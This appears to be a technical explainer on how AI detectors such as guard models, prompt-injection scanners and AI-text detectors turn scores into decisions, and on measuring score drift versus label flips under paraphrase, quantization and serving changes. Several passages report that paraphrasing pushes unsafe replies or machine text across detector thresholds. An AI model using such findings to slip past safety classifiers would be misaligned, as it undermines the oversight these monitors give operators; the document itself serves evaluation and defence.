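# Score Drift and Decision Flips in AI Detectors: What Each Measures and How to Report Both

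## How does a detector turn a score into a decision?

AI detectors are programs that flag a text, an image or a recording if it seems to belong to a target class. Safety classifiers, or guard models, check a chatbot's traffic for harmful requests and answers. Prompt-injection and jailbreak detectors check text for attempts to make a language model ignore its instructions or safety training. AI-text detectors are meant to distinguish machine writing from human writing, and deepfake detectors do something similar for faces, voices and video. In most detectors, a model computes a numerical score, and a fixed rule compares that score with a cut-off, called the threshold, to produce a label.

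To test whether a detector is robust, researchers usually change an input in a way that should not matter, such as paraphrasing a sentence or compressing a video, and run the detector again. Some then report how far the score moved, while others count how many labels changed. The two measures can give very different results, because a large change in score may not cross the threshold, while a small one can if the score started close to it.

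### From prompt to label

Suppose a user types "How do I pick the lock on a garden shed?" into a chatbot with a guard model in front of it. Many guard models are language models fine-tuned to answer one question in one word. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one from Meta. Its first output token (a token is a word or a piece of one) is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that token is the score.

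Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, write out the arithmetic for a guard of this kind. Before it emits a token, the model assigns a raw number to each candidate. With z_unsafe and z_safe for the two candidates that matter, the probability of "unsafe" is

p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(z_unsafe) gives p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z = z_unsafe − z_safe. This z is the logit, an unbounded score that is positive when "unsafe" scores higher than "safe" and negative when it scores lower. The sigmoid function converts z into a probability. If the shed question gets 3.1 for "unsafe" and 1.9 for "safe" (invented numbers), then z = 1.2 and p = 0.77.

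*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses probes, which are small classifiers that take the guarded model's internal activations as input. A probe also outputs one logit, which a sigmoid turns into a number between 0 and 1.

Next comes the comparison. With a threshold τ on the probability, the detector flags the input if p ≥ τ. Because the sigmoid always rises with z, this rule has an exact equivalent on the logit scale: p ≥ τ holds exactly when exp(−z) ≤ (1 − τ)/τ, that is, when z ≥ t, where

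t = ln(τ/(1 − τ)).

On the logit scale, a threshold of 0.5 becomes t = 0, and a threshold of 0.95 becomes t = ln 19 ≈ 2.944. The margin, m = z − t, is the score's signed distance from the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the shed question has a margin of 1.2 and the guard flags it. At 0.95, its margin is −1.74 and the guard lets it through, although neither the question nor the model has changed.

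The value of p can depend on an adjustable setting as well as on the input, so it shouldn't be read too literally as the chance that the input is harmful. The formula in *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's account of its own moderation models, divides the log-likelihoods of the "Yes" and "No" tokens by a temperature T before combining them. The published results use T = 1, which has no effect. With T = 2, the shed question's logit would halve to 0.6 and its probability would drop to 0.65, even though the evidence is the same. A guard with a threshold of 0.5 would still flag the question, but one with a threshold of 0.7 would not.

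### From label to action

The simplest policy blocks whatever the detector flags and allows the rest, but many systems also have an outcome in between. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) describes a guard for prompts in Bangla that divides its probability among three classes: unsafe, safe, and "safe-sensitive", meaning a harmless request on a delicate subject. The guard refuses a prompt if the unsafe class gets 0.43 or more. Otherwise, it sends the prompt to review if no class gets more than 0.55, and allows it if one does. A prompt with 0.42 for unsafe, 0.50 for safe and 0.08 for safe-sensitive therefore goes to review, and a shift of 0.01 towards unsafe would turn the review into a refusal. In the paper's experiments, both outcomes kept the prompt from the chatbot, so this shift would change little besides the canned reply.

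Kramár and colleagues also use two thresholds. A prompt that scores below the lower one passes, a prompt that scores above the upper one counts as an attack, and anything in between goes to a slower, more expensive language model to be classified again. The simplest version of this scheme defers every prompt whose logit lies within some distance δ of the threshold.

The consequences of a flag depend on the action it triggers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence at Anthropic in which a flag from the lightweight first classifier only passes the exchange on to a better one. About 10% of traffic is passed on this way, which would be far too much if every flag meant a refusal. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) lists human review, takedown and a posting ban among the actions that may follow a risk score.

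### Where the threshold comes from

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. Recall is the share of true targets that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so whoever sets the threshold is trading missed targets against false alarms.

The easiest choice of threshold is 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models in Southeast Asian languages, treats it as the common default and shows that it can lower F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct). For two fine-tuned guards, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. For Gemma-3-it 27B, a general model used as a guard without fine-tuning, F1 barely changed with the threshold.

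An operator with labelled validation data can choose the threshold that maximises F1 or minimises some error measure. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about computer security. These weights are a policy choice, and different weights would give a different threshold for the same probe. Published F1 figures also depend on how the threshold was chosen. *ShieldGemma* reports "optimal F1", the value at the threshold that makes F1 highest, which may not be the threshold an operator would have fixed beforehand.

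Operators whose main concern is disrupting ordinary users start from the false-positive rate. They run the detector on harmless data and set the threshold so that it flags only the share they are willing to accept. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) uses a set of benign emails to do this for a perplexity filter. Cunningham and colleagues tuned a classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. That figure is a flag rate rather than a false-positive rate, because some of the conversations may be harmful, although few are likely to contain requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which the classifier is designed to detect.

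Prompt-injection scanners often use thresholds well above 0.5. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) recommends 0.98 for a scanner named Vigil, or 0.999 where false positives are critical. Another scanner in the same comparison uses a second language model to produce a detection score and has a preset threshold of 0.9. Recalculating that threshold raised recall from 0.885 to 0.914 with one GPT model as the scorer and from 0.638 to 0.868 with another, but it also slightly increased false positives.

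On the logit scale these thresholds are further apart than they look:

| Threshold | τ (probability) | t (logit) |
|---|---|---|
| Best F1 for two fine-tuned guard models | about 0.1 | about −2.20 |
| Refusal in the Bangla prompt guard | 0.43 | −0.28 |
| Common default | 0.5 | 0 |
| Preset of the second-model scanner | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| The stricter guard in the shed example | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Vigil, recommended | 0.98 | 3.89 |
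| Vigil, where false positives are critical | 0.999 | 6.91 |

The rows belong to different detectors, and a logit of 3 from one does not necessarily mean the same thing as a logit of 3 from another.

Tuning a threshold requires scores that are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guard that reasons in text before giving its verdict, and finds that 99.8% of its scores are zero or one. Moving the threshold between those values therefore changes almost no decisions. When false positives were limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

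Researchers often compare detectors without choosing a threshold by using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. But AUROC averages over every possible false-positive rate, including many that no operator would tolerate. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) report an AUROC of 0.987 on English jailbreaks for Meta's first PromptGuard detector and 0.98 for the larger version of its successor. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the first detector caught 21.2% of the attacks, while the successor caught 97.5%.

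### Scores that are not probabilities

Some detectors output numbers that cannot sensibly be converted to logits. The usual example is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text and has no upper limit. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tests a filter meant to catch the gibberish that some automated attacks add to a request. The filter rejects a prompt if its log perplexity exceeds the highest value for any prompt in AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests. By design, it therefore lets all of those requests through. It flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts from another collection. Anomaly scores, which measure how far an input lies from a stock of normal examples, also have their own units.

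Detectors can also differ in whether a high or a low score indicates AI text. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) describes the AI-text detector Binoculars, which divides a text's log perplexity by a baseline that it computes from two language models together. A low ratio suggests a machine author, so the detector flags texts that fall below the threshold. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of detectors on disaster-related posts, negates the ratio so that a high score means "AI" for every detector in the comparison.

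On such scales, the margin is the distance from score to threshold in the detector's own units, so it can't be compared directly with a margin on another scale. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) gives the scores of two rival detectors for one machine-written passage. DetectGPT scored it 0.14, below that detector's threshold of 0.17, and so classified it as human-written. GPTZero put the probability of AI authorship at 49.71%. The passage misses DetectGPT's threshold by 0.03 and would miss a 50% threshold on GPTZero by 0.0029, but these distances alone don't show which detector came closer to catching it.

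### Drift, flips and changed populations

Score drift is the change in an input's score between two conditions, such as before and after a paraphrase. A decision flip is a change in the input's label between two conditions, at a stated threshold. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example of both. A guard model, whose higher scores mean safer, gave the reply "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a score of 0.98 and the reply "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41. If we invert the scores so that higher means less safe, the score rose from 0.02 to 0.59 and the logit rose from −3.89 to 0.36, a drift of 4.26. The label flipped at the paper's threshold of 0.5, but with a threshold of 0.95 on the inverted score, the same drift would not have changed the label.

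One could object that the second reply gives a hint about the request that the first does not. Every measurement of drift or flips depends on someone judging that two inputs are versions of the same thing, and the figures are only as reliable as that judgement.

A change in the population of inputs differs from drift and flips because it involves no pairs. Kramár and colleagues tested one of their probes on short cyber-attack prompts and on attacks embedded in very long contexts. At the same threshold, the probe missed 10% of the short prompts and 88% of the long ones. The long prompts came from a separate set of harmful queries, so no individual prompt drifted or flipped. Milder changes in the inputs also shift the error rate at a fixed threshold. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set a threshold for 5% false positives on training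 data and got 5.9% on test data.

One benchmark can contain both situations. Hassan and Hossain rewrote 482 Bangla prompts in Roman letters and with noisy spelling, and many of them with English words mixed in, then counted how often the safety decision changed across versions of the same prompt. They call the result "script-drift", though by the definitions above it is a count of decision flips. Their regional-dialect prompts came from another source and have no standard-Bangla versions, so a higher error rate on them would show a difference between populations but not how many decisions dialect had reversed.

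Where the pairs exist, a robustness study can measure, for each pair, how far the detector's output moved and whether the action changed.

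## Why can a score move far without changing the label?

For one such pair, let m be the original input's margin on the logit scale. If the score drifts by δ and the threshold stays fixed, the new margin is m + δ. A flagged input (m ≥ 0) loses its flag when δ < −m, and an unflagged input (m < 0) gains one when δ ≥ −m. To change the label, the drift must therefore point towards the threshold and have a size of at least |m|. Even a large drift leaves the label unchanged if it points away from the threshold or is smaller than |m|.

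*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) applies the same condition to reward models, which score chatbot replies so that training can favour the better ones. When a reward model compares two replies, the margin is the difference between their scores. Quantization, which stores the model's weights in fewer bits, adds an error to that margin. The preferred reply changes exactly when this error changes the margin's sign.

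### Two inputs, two thresholds

Suppose that input A's logit falls from 6 to 2 after a paraphrase, and input B's falls from 0.3 to −0.2 (invented numbers). Whether either label flips depends on the threshold:

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 6 → 2 | 0.3 → −0.2 |
| Probability | 0.998 → 0.881 | 0.574 → 0.450 |
| Margin at τ = 0.5 (t = 0) | 6 → 2 | 0.3 → −0.2 |
| Label at τ = 0.5 | flagged both times | flips |
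| Margin at τ = 0.95 (t = 2.94) | 3.06 → −0.94 | −2.64 → −3.14 |
| Label at τ = 0.95 | flips | unflagged both times |

With a threshold of 0.5, A falls by 4 and keeps its flag, while B falls by only 0.5 and loses its flag. With a threshold of 0.95, A loses its flag because it starts only 3.06 above the threshold, while B stays unflagged because it starts well below the threshold and moves further below it. Whether A moved much further than B depends on the scale, since their probabilities fell by almost the same amount (0.117 and 0.124).

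### What keeps a label where it is

A label can stay the same because the score started far from the threshold or because the score moved further from the threshold. It can also stay the same because the detector misclassified the input from the start, in which case a stable label is not reassuring.

Speaker verification illustrates the effect of margin. A system accepts or rejects a claimed identity by comparing the similarity of two voice recordings with a threshold. In *On Low-Bit Quantization Errors in Speaker Verification*, Leguillier, Matrouf and colleagues (2026) trained versions of such a system with 4-, 3- and 2-bit weights and compared their scores with those of the 32-bit original. They counted harmful flips, which are changes from a right decision to a wrong one. With 2-bit weights, the smaller of their two networks made a harmful flip in 23.9% of trials whose original score was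 within 0.01 of the threshold. The rate was 3.4% for trials between 0.05 and 0.1 away, and 0.016% for those more than 0.1 away.

The 4-bit version of the same network drifted about half as far on average as the 2-bit version (0.015 against 0.030 over three related test sets). Its harmful-flip rate right beside the threshold was nearly as high, at 20.4%, but between 0.05 and 0.1 away it was only 0.14%, about a twenty-fourth of the 2-bit rate. This is roughly what we would expect from the crossing condition. Next to the threshold, almost any drift is big enough to cross it, so the outcome depends mostly on the drift's direction, and halving its size makes little difference. Size matters much more further away, where small drifts can't reach the threshold.

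A wide margin prevents a flip only when the drift is smaller than the margin. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) examines compressed versions of Clef-flash, a model that picks an answer from a list of options. Questions on which the original model gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 made up 16.3% of the set but accounted for 86% to 100% of the flips, depending on the compressed version. But one 4-bit version also changed the answer on 11 of the 18,125 questions where the original gave its top answer a probability of at least 0.9.

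Paraphrases can move scores much further than rounding does. Pinneri and Louizos grouped chatbot replies by the safety score that a guard model gave the original wording, then checked whether at least one paraphrase crossed 0.5. Among replies that originally scored 0.25 or less, meaning confidently unsafe, between 36% and 75% had a paraphrase that crossed, depending on the guard. Those scores had to rise by at least 0.25, or 1.10 on the logit scale, to cross. Among replies that originally scored 0.75 or more, which would have to fall by at least the same amount, the rate was below 1% for all six guards.

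It's not clear why the two groups differ so much. The safe replies may have started with scores much further from the cutoff. The small language model that wrote the paraphrases may also have softened some toxic replies. The same model judged whether the meaning had survived. Several of the rates for unsafe replies are round numbers (50%, 60% and 75%), which may mean that the group was small.

The direction of a score change matters as much as its size, and often depends on the input's class. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports scores before and after paraphrasing from Fast-DetectGPT, an AI-text detector whose higher scores indicate machine writing. The mean score fell from 4.56 to −0.50 for machine text and from −0.24 to −1.68 for human text. With an illustrative threshold of 2, the average machine text would no longer be flagged. The average human text would stay unflagged despite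 drifting by 1.44, because it started below the threshold and moved down.

Image detectors can have the opposite bias. *BIAS-ID* (2026) reports that three detectors of AI-generated images tend to give enlarged images higher scores. If a detector already flags a generated image, a higher score doesn't change the label, but the same increase brings a real photograph closer to being falsely flagged.

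Some changes push the scores of both classes towards the threshold. In the speaker-verification study, 2-bit weights lowered the scores of matching voices and raised those of non-matching ones. Even this kind of drift can leave labels unchanged if it shrinks in proportion to the margin. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) finds that, in models that answer questions about images, adding irrelevant text changes a margin m to roughly a·m + b, where a and b are constants. Under this formula, an input lands on the boundary if its original margin was −b/a.

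With a = 0.8 and b = −1 (invented values), that boundary is at 1.25. An input with a margin of 1 drifts by −1.2 and ends at −0.2, so its label flips. An input with a margin of 6 drifts by −2.2, nearly twice as far, but ends at 3.8 and keeps its label. If b were zero, every score would move a fifth of the way to the threshold and no label would flip.

A rescaling of this kind can badly distort the probabilities while changing few decisions. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) deleted six layers from a 421-million-parameter model that, like Clef-flash, chooses among named options. On questions like those in its training data, only 0.9% of its decisions changed, but its calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, rose from 5.9% to 39.2%. Dividing all the logits by one fitted temperature can't change which option ranks first, but it reduced the error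 to 3.6%.

Rescaling doesn't fully explain the result, because Khan and Tiwari also found that compression shifted margins by a constant rather than shrinking them. On questions from outside the model's training family, deleting the same six layers did change 9.1% of the decisions.

A score can also move far without changing the label when the input starts on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses a jailbreak, giving it a logit of −1, and a paraphrase then lowers the logit to −4. The label stays the same, but the detector missed the attack both times. A study that counts only attacks that went from caught to missed would leave this one out. A detector with low recall catches few attacks before paraphrasing, so few can go from caught to missed, and its flip rate can look reassuring for that reason alone.

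### The limit on a probability, and the lack of one on a logit

In a two-class detector, a probability can move by at most the larger of τ and 1 − τ without changing the label. If the detector flags the input both times, both probabilities lie between τ and 1, so they differ by at most 1 − τ. If it lets the input through both times, both lie between 0 and τ, so they differ by less than τ.

At a threshold of 0.5, a score can move by up to half the scale without changing the label. At a threshold of 0.98, the score of a flagged input can move by at most 0.02 if the input is to stay flagged, while the score of an unflagged input can rise from 0.01 to 0.97 without the input being flagged.

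*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* reports how much the "unsafe" score of one input varies when the same model receives differently worded instructions. Across seven models and two benchmarks, the average standard deviation per input ranged from 0.16 to 0.30. Scores between 0 and 1 that all fall on the same side of 0.5 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.25, so where the average was 0.30, at least some inputs must have had scores on both sides. An average of 0.16 doesn't prove that any did, but in all 14 combinations of model and benchmark, labels disagreed more for the inputs with the most variable scores than for those with the least variable.

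A logit has no upper limit, so it can rise from 1 to 40 and stay above a threshold of 0. Most of that rise barely changes the probability, because the sigmoid flattens out. Raising the logit from 6 to 20 adds only 0.0025 to the probability.

Raw class scores can move even further without any effect. If a guard's raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe" both rise by 5, the logit, the probability and the label do not change.

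### The same text under different serving conditions

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, measured scores and labels together on a large set of text classifiers. The classifiers sorted film reviews by sentiment, news by topic and other texts by emotion, and none were safety detectors. Each chose the class with the highest probability, which for two classes means a threshold of 0.5. The researchers trained 180 of them from scratch, using four designs in three sizes, on five datasets, with three random seeds each. They kept the 158 whose validation accuracy beat guessing by at least 15% in relative terms, because a classifier that gives every text the same label never flips and would look perfectly stable.

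Kasa and colleagues kept the text and the trained model fixed and varied only the conditions for running it, such as the number format, the hardware and the batch size (the number of texts processed at once). Repeated runs under identical conditions gave outputs that matched to the last bit, so any difference between runs came from the condition they had changed.

Batch size can affect a score because computers round after each addition. Summing the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, and the order depends partly on the shape of the batch. In 32-bit arithmetic (fp32), changing the batch shape flipped no labels in 226,104 comparisons and moved probabilities by less than 0.00001. In bf16, a 16-bit format that rounds much more coarsely, the same kind of change moved one prediction's probabilities by 56.7 percentage points.

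Label flips under bf16 were concentrated where the two leading classes had nearly equal logits. The flip rate was 30.6% when the gap between those logits was below 0.01, and 0.18% when it was 0.25 or more. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) found a sharper pattern in a small language model's choice of the next token. Increasing the batch size from 1 to 32 changed 62 of 32,640 choices, and in all 62 the two leading logits had been less than 0.05 apart.

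Kasa and colleagues place the 56.7-point movement in the widest-margin group, "where no label changes". Since 0.18% of labels in that group did flip, the phrase presumably refers to this one prediction. If its label held, the prediction can't have come from a two-class dataset, where a score can move at most 50 points without changing the label.

With K classes, the winning class always has at least 1/K of the probability, so its score can move by at most 1 − 1/K without changing the label, or 80 points for five classes. For example, a four-class prediction could go from 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 to 0.333, 0.300, 0.200 and 0.167. The first class's score falls by 56.7 points, but it still wins narrowly. This figure does not apply to a binary detector with a threshold of 0.5.

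Padding affected labels much more than batch size did. Texts in a batch must have equal length, so the software adds filler tokens to the shorter ones. In this study's GPT-2 models, the filler went on the left and positions were counted from the start of the padded text. Adding filler therefore changed the position number of every real word, which in effect changed the model's input. Changing the amount of filler flipped 20.1% of labels in the two GPT-2 designs and none in the two BERT designs, which had their filler on the right.

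Even when the top two logits were at least 4 apart, padding flipped 51 of 46,006 two-class decisions and 312 of 74,745 decisions with more classes. At the same margin, changing the number format or moving the model from a GPU to a CPU flipped no labels in 3.65 million comparisons. When padding left the label unchanged, a class's score could still move by as much as 5.09 in the small models and 20.84 in the large ones.

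Kasa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained GPT-2 models, then changed them to number only the real words, without retraining. This cut the padding flips to one in 29,463. But five of the fifteen models then gave every text the same label, which made much of this stability worthless. Models that also used the new numbering in training kept their accuracy and had no padding flips.

### Equal flip rates, unequal drift

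The study also compares two larger changes that an operator might make to a "fully generative" classifier, which calculates how probable the whole text is under each class. One is moving from a GPU with 32-bit arithmetic to a CPU with 8-bit integers. The other is serving under heavy load, with large batches and variable padding. On the same dataset, both changes flipped the same share of labels and moved the probabilities by similar amounts. But the heavy load moved the raw scores several times further on average than the move to the CPU did, and far further in the worst case.

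A score can move far without changing the label if it starts far from the decision boundary. According to Kasa and colleagues, the migration shifts nearly all scores slightly, which is enough to flip predictions close to the boundary. Padding under load moves a few scores very far, but often these are confident predictions with plenty of room to move before they cross the boundary.

Two sets of score changes can flip the same labels but have very different mean logit drift. Suppose a detector flags 100 inputs, two with a margin of 0.1 and 98 with a margin of 10. If every logit falls by 0.2, two labels flip and the mean drift is 0.2. If the logits of the two close inputs fall by 0.2 and the other 98 fall by 4, the same two labels flip, but the mean drift is 3.9. In both cases the probabilities move by less than half a percentage point on average. Someone monitoring only logits would consider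 the second set of changes nearly twenty times worse than the first, a difference they would not see if they monitored only labels.

### A certificate for stable labels

Kasa and colleagues extend the size requirement in the crossing condition to any number of classes. Let d be the gap between the two highest probabilities before the change, and let TV be the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. Under their certificate, the predicted class cannot change if d > 2·TV.

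Probabilities sum to 1, so the total that some classes lose equals the total that others gain, and each total is TV. No single class can lose or gain more than that. The leading class therefore drops by at most TV and any rival rises by at most TV, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2·TV. If the gap was larger than 2·TV to start with, the leading class stays ahead and the label doesn't change.

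Input B from the earlier example has a gap of 0.149, which is less than twice its total variation (0.249), so the certificate doesn't cover it, and its label flips at a threshold of 0.5. Input A has a gap of 0.995, which is more than twice its total variation (0.233), so its label is safe at that threshold.

An equivalent bound applies to logits. If no class's logit changes by more than ε, the label can flip only if the gap between the two leading logits is at most 2ε. The paper notes a sharper version that replaces 2ε with the difference between the largest and smallest changes, so a shift common to all classes has no effect. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a related result for image classifiers, that a flip requires a gap of at most √2 times the square root of the sum of the squared logit changes. This result needs no assumptions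 about the classifier.

The certificate's condition, d ≤ 2·TV, is necessary for a flip but not sufficient. With two classes, it reduces to |p − 0.5| ≤ |Δp|, where Δp is the change in probability. This accounts for the size of the drift but not its direction. In a set of film-review predictions, all 375 flips met the condition, but only 56.5% of the predictions that met it had flipped. If the task had two classes, nearly all the others must have moved away from the threshold.

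The certificate is harder to use in advance, because TV is known only after running the model under both conditions. An operator who wants to skip the second run needs an upper limit on TV for the change in question. Because d is at most 1, the certificate can never apply when TV is 0.5 or more. It therefore could not have applied to the prediction that moved by 56.7 points, although that label did not change.

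The more serious limitation for detectors is that the certificate guarantees only that the leading class stays the same, which covers a threshold of 0.5 but no other. At a threshold of 0.95, input A loses its flag even though it satisfies d > 2·TV by a wide margin. A binary detector would need a condition based on its own threshold τ, under which the label is safe if |p − τ| > |Δp|.

Kasa and colleagues measured how often this matters by fitting a threshold for each class under the reference conditions and then keeping it fixed. Changing the batch size from 32 to 8 flipped no labels in 799,620 pairs but changed the threshold decision in about three (0.0004%). Changing from fp32 to bf16 altered 3.1% of threshold decisions, and changing the padding altered 18.5%. Both changes flipped a smaller share of labels.

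They also tested a repair on one film-review classifier running in bf16. They kept the fast result for most test texts and recomputed the rest in fp32, one text at a time. Recomputing the 22% of predictions with the smallest gap between the two classes caught all 44 changed labels. For a decision threshold of 0.8, recomputing the 4% of predictions closest to 0.8 caught 18 of the 21 changed decisions.

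## How should score drift be measured?

To measure drift, a researcher scores the same inputs under a reference condition and again under a changed one. The drift of input i is d_i = z_i′ − z_i, where z_i is its logit under the reference condition and z_i′ is its logit under the changed one. This gives one drift value per input, and any summary of these values loses some information.

Suppose paraphrasing ten flagged inputs changes their logits by −6, −0.5, −0.5, −0.2, −0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 (invented numbers).

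| Statistic | Value | What it conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Mean signed drift (average of d_i) | −0.6 | Changes that cancel. Nine of these ten do so exactly, and one input supplies the whole average. |
| Mean absolute drift (average of \|d_i\|) | 0.88 | Direction, and whether many inputs moved a little or a few moved a lot. |
| Median absolute drift | 0.3 | Anything that happens to fewer than half the inputs, including the fall of 6. |
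| Upper quantile (here, the largest \|d_i\|) | 6 | What usually happens. In a small sample it also depends on one or two inputs. |
| Share moving towards the threshold | 50% | Size. A fall of 0.2 counts as much as a fall of 6. |

For the last row, an input counts as moving towards the threshold if its drift and starting margin have opposite signs. This includes inputs that crossed the threshold and kept going.

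*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports real cases of such disagreement. It compares language models that score research proposals with their successors on the same proposals. The newer Mistral model scored a test set 0.65 standard deviations higher on average, but the median change was zero because 46% of the proposals got the same score from both versions. The newer Gemma model scored a larger pool only 0.11 standard deviations lower on average, but scores for the third that human reviewers rated lowest fell by 0.80, while scores for the middle and top thirds rose by 0.20 and 0.43.

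### Logits or probabilities?

A fall in logit from 10 to 6 lowers the probability by 0.0024, while a fall from 1 to −1 lowers it by 0.462. The first drift is twice as large in logits but about 190 times smaller in probability. For small changes, Δp ≈ p(1 − p)·Δz, where p is the probability and z is the logit. The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and is only 0.000045 at a logit of 10.

Whether logits or probabilities are more useful depends on the threshold. The fall in logit from 10 to 6 would cross the stricter of Vigil's two recommended thresholds (a logit of 6.91), but the probability rounds to 1.00 both times at two decimal places. At a probability threshold of 0.5, the same fall would not change the decision, although it looks alarming on the logit scale.

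The choice of scale can change a finding. Kasa and colleagues compared their large and small models in cases where padding left the label unchanged. The largest logit change was about four times as big in the large models, but the average total variation was only twice as big (0.144 compared with 0.072).

Text length also affects drift if a detector sums per-token scores. If each token's contribution moves by at most ε, the total for L tokens can move by as much as Lε. Kasa and colleagues cut the same 256 film reviews to different lengths and changed the batch size in bf16. The maximum logit change grew from 0.41 at 32 tokens to 1.53 at 256 tokens. A detector that averages over tokens has a bound of ε at any length, so raw drift from the two designs isn't comparable on long texts.

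### Making drift comparable between detectors

Dividing all of a detector's logits by 2, as a temperature of 2 does, halves its drift. The labels stay the same as long as the operator also halves the threshold t, and a threshold of 0 needs no change. A developer could therefore make a detector look twice as stable without making it any more reliable. We cannot use raw logit drift to compare detectors unless we first divide it by a quantity that scales with the logits.

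One option is the distance between the classes. *Attacking Only Half the Data* defines the shift of a class C as

Δ(C) = (mean drift of the inputs in C) / (mean clean score of machine text − mean clean score of human text).

Multiplying every score by a constant changes the top and bottom equally, and adding a constant changes neither, so the shift stays the same. A shift of −1 for machine text means its average score has fallen to the clean average for human text. In the earlier paraphrasing experiment with Fast-DetectGPT, dividing by the clean gap of 4.80 gives shifts of −1.05 for machine text and −0.30 for human text. The new gap divided by the clean gap is 1 + Δ(machine) − Δ(human), or about 0.25, which matches the fall from 4.80 to 1.18.

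Dividing drift by the gap between the two classes' average scores requires labelled inputs from both classes. It also treats that gap as a measure of how well the detector separates the classes, which ignores how widely scores vary within each class. When a detector is poor, the two averages are nearly equal, so dividing by the gap makes even a small drift look large.

A second option is Cohen's d, which divides the mean drift by the standard deviation of the scores, usually pooled over the two conditions. It needs no labels, but it assumes the inputs are a representative mix and the spread of their scores stays roughly the same. Neither assumption held for Zhang and Yang's Mistral models. On the test set, the standard deviation across proposals fell from 0.94 points to 0.31. A half-point rise would give a d of 0.53 with the old model's standard deviation, 1.61 with the new model's, and about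 0.71 with the pooled value. Zhang and Yang call their own figure of 0.65 fragile for this reason.

The measured drift also depends on the choice of inputs. For a pair of GPT models, the same study found a shift of 0.45 standard deviations on the test set and 0.73 on the pool, using each set's own standard deviation. Some authors divide by the standard deviation of the drifts instead, which measures the shift relative to how much it varies between inputs. If every score falls by 0.009 to 0.011, that ratio is very large because the change is so consistent, but the change may still be too small to matter.

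The third option divides each input's drift by its own margin. With the sign reversed, the ratio is

r_i = −d_i / m_i.

A negative r_i means the input's score moved away from the threshold, a value of 0.5 means it covered half the distance, and a value above 1 means it crossed. Input A from the earlier example, whose logit fell from 6 to 2, has an r_i of 0.67 at a threshold of 0.5 and 1.31 at a threshold of 0.95. Input B, whose logit fell from 0.3 to −0.2, has an r_i of 1.67 at a threshold of 0.5.

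The ratio of drift to margin is the only one of the three measures that takes the threshold into account, so it has to be recalculated for every threshold. It shouldn't be averaged, because an input with a margin of 0.01 that drifts by 0.3 towards the threshold has a ratio of 30, and a handful of these would dominate the mean. The median and upper quantiles are safer.

### Paired scores and whole distributions

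An operator watching live traffic seldom sees the same input twice, and can only compare this month's scores as a group with last month's. Several statistics do this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) reviews two of the best known:

- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions. For a detector, this means that the share of flagged inputs can't have changed by more than this amount at any threshold. Because it uses only the order of the scores, it is the same for logits and probabilities.
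- The Wasserstein distance is the minimum cost of turning one distribution into the other. With equal numbers of scores, you sort both lists and average the differences between scores of the same rank.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes the population stability index (PSI) as something of an industry standard in credit scoring. To calculate it, an analyst sorts the scores into bins and sums (q − p)·ln(q/p) over the bins, where p and q are a bin's shares of the scores in the earlier and later samples. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the usual rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 indicates a very slight change and one above 0.2 a significant change.

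None of these three statistics can detect an exchange of scores between inputs. If one input's logit falls from 2 to −1 while another's rises from −1 to 2, the set of scores is unchanged, so all three statistics are zero. But each logit has drifted by 3, and both labels have flipped at a threshold of 0.5.

The Wasserstein distance still sets limits on paired drift. It can't be smaller than the size of the mean signed drift, because scores must move at least that far on average to shift the mean by that amount. It can't exceed the mean absolute drift, because the changes that actually happened are one way of turning the first distribution into the second. In the exchange above, the mean signed drift and the Wasserstein distance are both 0, and the mean absolute drift is 3. If every score moves by the same amount in the same direction, all three are equal in size.

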